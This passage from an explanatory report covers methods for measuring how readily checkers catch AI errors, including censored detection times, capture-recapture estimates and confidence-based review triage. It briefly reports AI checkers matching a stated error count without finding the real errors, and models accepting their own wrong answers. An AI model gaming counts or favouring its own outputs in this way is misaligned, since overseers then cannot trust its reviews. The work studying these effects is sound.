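People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the share of wrong outputs in the test should ideally match real work, but a realistic share requires checking many more outputs. To include 100 errors from a model, an evaluator needs 100 correct outputs if half of the pool is wrong, but 1,900 if 5% is wrong. One compromise is to compare the models at a high share of errors and then repeat a small part of the test at a realistic share. The share should be the same for both models, or checkers may learn to distrust one model's style.

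All checkers also need the same information about how many errors to expect. Lijo's AI reviewer checked far less when its instructions understated the error rate. But telling an AI checker the exact number of errors can lead it to report that many without finding more of the real ones. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), when the prompt gave the number of errors in a passage, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, while its score for overlap with the real errors stayed at 0.20.

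### Errors that checkers do not find in time

If a checker fails to find an error within a ten-minute limit, we know only that the error's detection time is longer than ten minutes. Statisticians call such a time censored. Leaving censored times out of an average removes the hardest errors from the result, which can reverse the ranking of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until each found error | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
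| Not found in 10 minutes | 1 | 7 |
| Mean time for found errors | 4.4 min | 2.0 min |
| Found within 2 minutes | 30% | 20% |
| Found within 5 minutes | 60% | 30% |
| Found within 10 minutes | 90% | 30% |

The detection curve shows that A's errors are easier to find, although the mean time suggests the opposite. At every point, checkers have found at least as large a share of A's errors as of B's, and by the end the share is three times as large. If A is wrong 10% of the time and B 5%, a ten-minute check leaves an escape rate of 1% for A and 3.5% for B.

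Counting each missed error as ten minutes gives averages of 5.0 minutes for A and 7.6 for B. That puts the models in the right order but understates the gap, since B's seven missed errors might each take an hour to find. The averages are still a fair summary if the evaluator states that each time was capped at ten minutes.

Under the exponential model of checking, the best estimate of κ is

*κ = total minutes spent looking ÷ number of errors found*

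Missed errors add to the minutes but not to the number found. The estimate of κ is 50/9, or 5.6 minutes, for A and 76/3, or about 25 minutes, for B. If κ were 25 minutes, checkers should have found only 11% of B's errors in the first three minutes, but they found 30%. B seems to make a few easy errors and many hard ones, so the evaluator should publish the whole curve.

Mistakes with censored times are common, and *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on medical data, lists several. Some agents counted patients whose records ended early as dead, and others counted them as survivors. The equivalent mistakes here would be to count a missed error as found at the time limit or as impossible to find.

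If every checker uses the full ten minutes, the curve is the share of errors found by each minute. If some sessions end early for an unrelated reason, such as a software crash, the evaluator can use the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a checker finds an error, the evaluator looks at the errors not yet found in sessions still running and calculates the share left after that find. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated share of all errors still unfound. Suppose ten sessions contain one error each. A checker finds one error at two minutes, a session crashes at four, and another checker finds an error at five. The estimated share still unfound is 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79%, so the estimated share found is about 21%.

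The method does not suit a checker who approves a wrong answer after three minutes and moves on. It assumes that, with more time, this checker would have been as likely to find the error as those who kept looking, but the answer may have already convinced the checker. The evaluator can either require everyone to use the full time or count an early approval as a miss for the remaining time. Requiring the full time measures how hard the errors are to find, while letting people stop when they like also measures whether the model's answers persuade them to stop too soon.

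The margin of error has to allow for repeated use of the same people and errors. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers who each did many tasks. When the calculation treated all the tasks as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. Recalculating the result with each worker left out in turn, and basing the interval on how much the result changed, raised this to 95%. The same problem arises when several checkers see each error, so *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) grouped its results by error, with 145 errors in total, when estimating the odds of detection.

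### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A short answer is either right or wrong, but a long report may contain errors that are not in any answer key. Two auditors working independently can provide an estimate of how many errors both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose the first auditor finds *n₁* errors, the second finds *n₂*, and *m* of them are the same. The second auditor found *m* of the first one's *n₁* errors, which suggests a detection probability of *m/n₁*. If the second auditor found that share of all the errors, then

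*total number of errors ≈ n₂ ÷ (m/n₁) = n₁ × n₂ / m*

If each auditor finds 18 errors and 13 of them are the same, the estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together they have found 23 different errors, so about two should remain unfound.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the report contains 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and that each auditor has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each would find 16 easy errors and 2 hard ones, and they would have about 13 in common, nearly all easy. The counts are the same as before, but 17 errors remain unfound instead of two. The large overlap makes the auditors look thorough, but it mostly shows that they find the same easy errors.

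If both auditors have the same chance *s* of finding a given error, but *s* varies between errors, the estimate comes out at roughly

*true total × (average of s)² / average of s²*

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the estimate tends to be too low. In the example, the fraction is 0.45²/0.325, or about 0.62, so the estimate is about 25 errors when there are 40.

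El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated this effect for software documents with 30 defects in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The typical estimate was 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two-thirds were hard.

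Estimates from real inspections were also too low. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested capture-recapture on inspections by software professionals at NASA, using requirements documents with known defects. They advise against the method with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

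The estimate can also be too high if the auditors look for different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. If an evaluator paired a person with an AI system, *m* could be very small even if few errors remained. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they increase *n₁* and *n₂* but rarely *m*, so the evaluator has to remove them first.

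An evaluation also needs a rule for deciding when two auditors have found the same error. Fox and colleagues had 618 verified findings from their audit of clinical notes. They counted about 265 distinct errors when they grouped findings that one correction would fix, but between 352 and 529 when they grouped findings with similar descriptions. A stricter matching rule gives a smaller *m* and a larger estimate.

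With few errors, *m* may even be zero, which makes the formula unusable. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by Chapman that always gives an answer:

*(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1*

It does not correct for hard errors, and it still gives about 25 in the example. When two auditors have similar training, the result is safer to read as a minimum.

### How much review a system needs

Many organisations review only the cases that look risky. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure what share of cases people would have to review for the whole process to reach a chosen reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a person.

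Let *c* be the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then

*reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming five percentage points above the 76% target. They then tested the thresholds unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76%. GLM-5.2 needed people to review only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

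Working alone, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. The difference comes from how well each model's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right verdict and a randomly chosen wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Even though people reviewed fewer of Sonnet 5's cases, about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

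Good flagging saves work because the flagged cases contain more of the errors than a random sample of the same size. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by estimated risk. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would cover an estimated 40% of the major errors, twice as many as reviewing a random 20%. Reviewing the riskiest 40% would cover an estimated 63%. These figures count every major error in the reviewed translations, whether or not a reviewer would recognise it. A panel of AI models decided which translations contained major errors.

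The review share can also depend on how finely a system grades its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%. No available threshold brought Qwen close to the target, so its reliability was 87%, well above what was required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

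Review share doesn't measure detectability, because no one reviewed the flagged cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, whichever system had produced them. If one system's errors were more convincing, its review share would be the same. They calculate that GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if this figure fell below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it fell below 67.7%. Suppose 40% of the reviewed cases are wrong, and reviewers correct half of those and accept all the right ones. Then 80% end up right, which is enough for Sonnet 5 but slightly too low for GPT-5.4. A timed detection study could replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure for each system.

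### Objections to a separate measure

Detectability depends on the checker as much as on the model. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, two AI reviewers with the same strict instructions checked the same notes, and one flagged 54.8% of them while the other flagged 27.8%. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of who checked, with what tools and for how long.

An evaluator can compare two models using the same checkers, but the ranking may not hold for other people. Specialists might easily spot a false claim about their own field that novices accept, while novices might catch arithmetic slips just as well as specialists do. An evaluator should choose checkers who resemble the intended users and, if those users vary widely, test more than one group.

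Human studies are also expensive. A study needs about 150 errors per model to distinguish a detection probability of 75% from one of 60%, assuming one verdict per error, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing two models, with as many correct outputs as wrong ones, therefore takes 600 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict and $50 an hour, that is 100 hours of checking and $5,000.

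Finding the errors may cost more than checking them. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has to answer about 7,500 questions to produce 150 errors, and more if another model has to get the same questions wrong. Each question needs a reliable reference answer, so the test becomes more expensive as models improve and more questions are needed to find enough errors. Evaluators could save money by using AI checkers for everything and human checkers for a sample, provided that both rank the models in the same order on that sample.

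If detectability became a target, developers could raise the score without helping anyone. Suppose a model makes four errors in 100 answers and checkers catch one, a detection rate of 25%. If it also made six obvious errors that checkers always caught, its detection rate would rise to 70%, but three errors would still go undetected and users would have six more to correct. Developers could game any single score, including v_bal, in a similar way. Publishing the error rate, detection curve and false alarms together would reveal the extra errors. It would also help to report how many questions the model declined to answer, and to keep some checkers and questions out of training so that a model can't just learn what one group notices.

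AI checkers may also share blind spots with the model they check. Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models do, so a checker should at least come from a different developer. Different models notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, three sets of AI reviewers used the same reviewing software, and all three flagged only about 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. But comparing AI reviewers cannot reveal errors that all of them missed, so people have to look for those in a random sample of the outputs that every AI checker approved.
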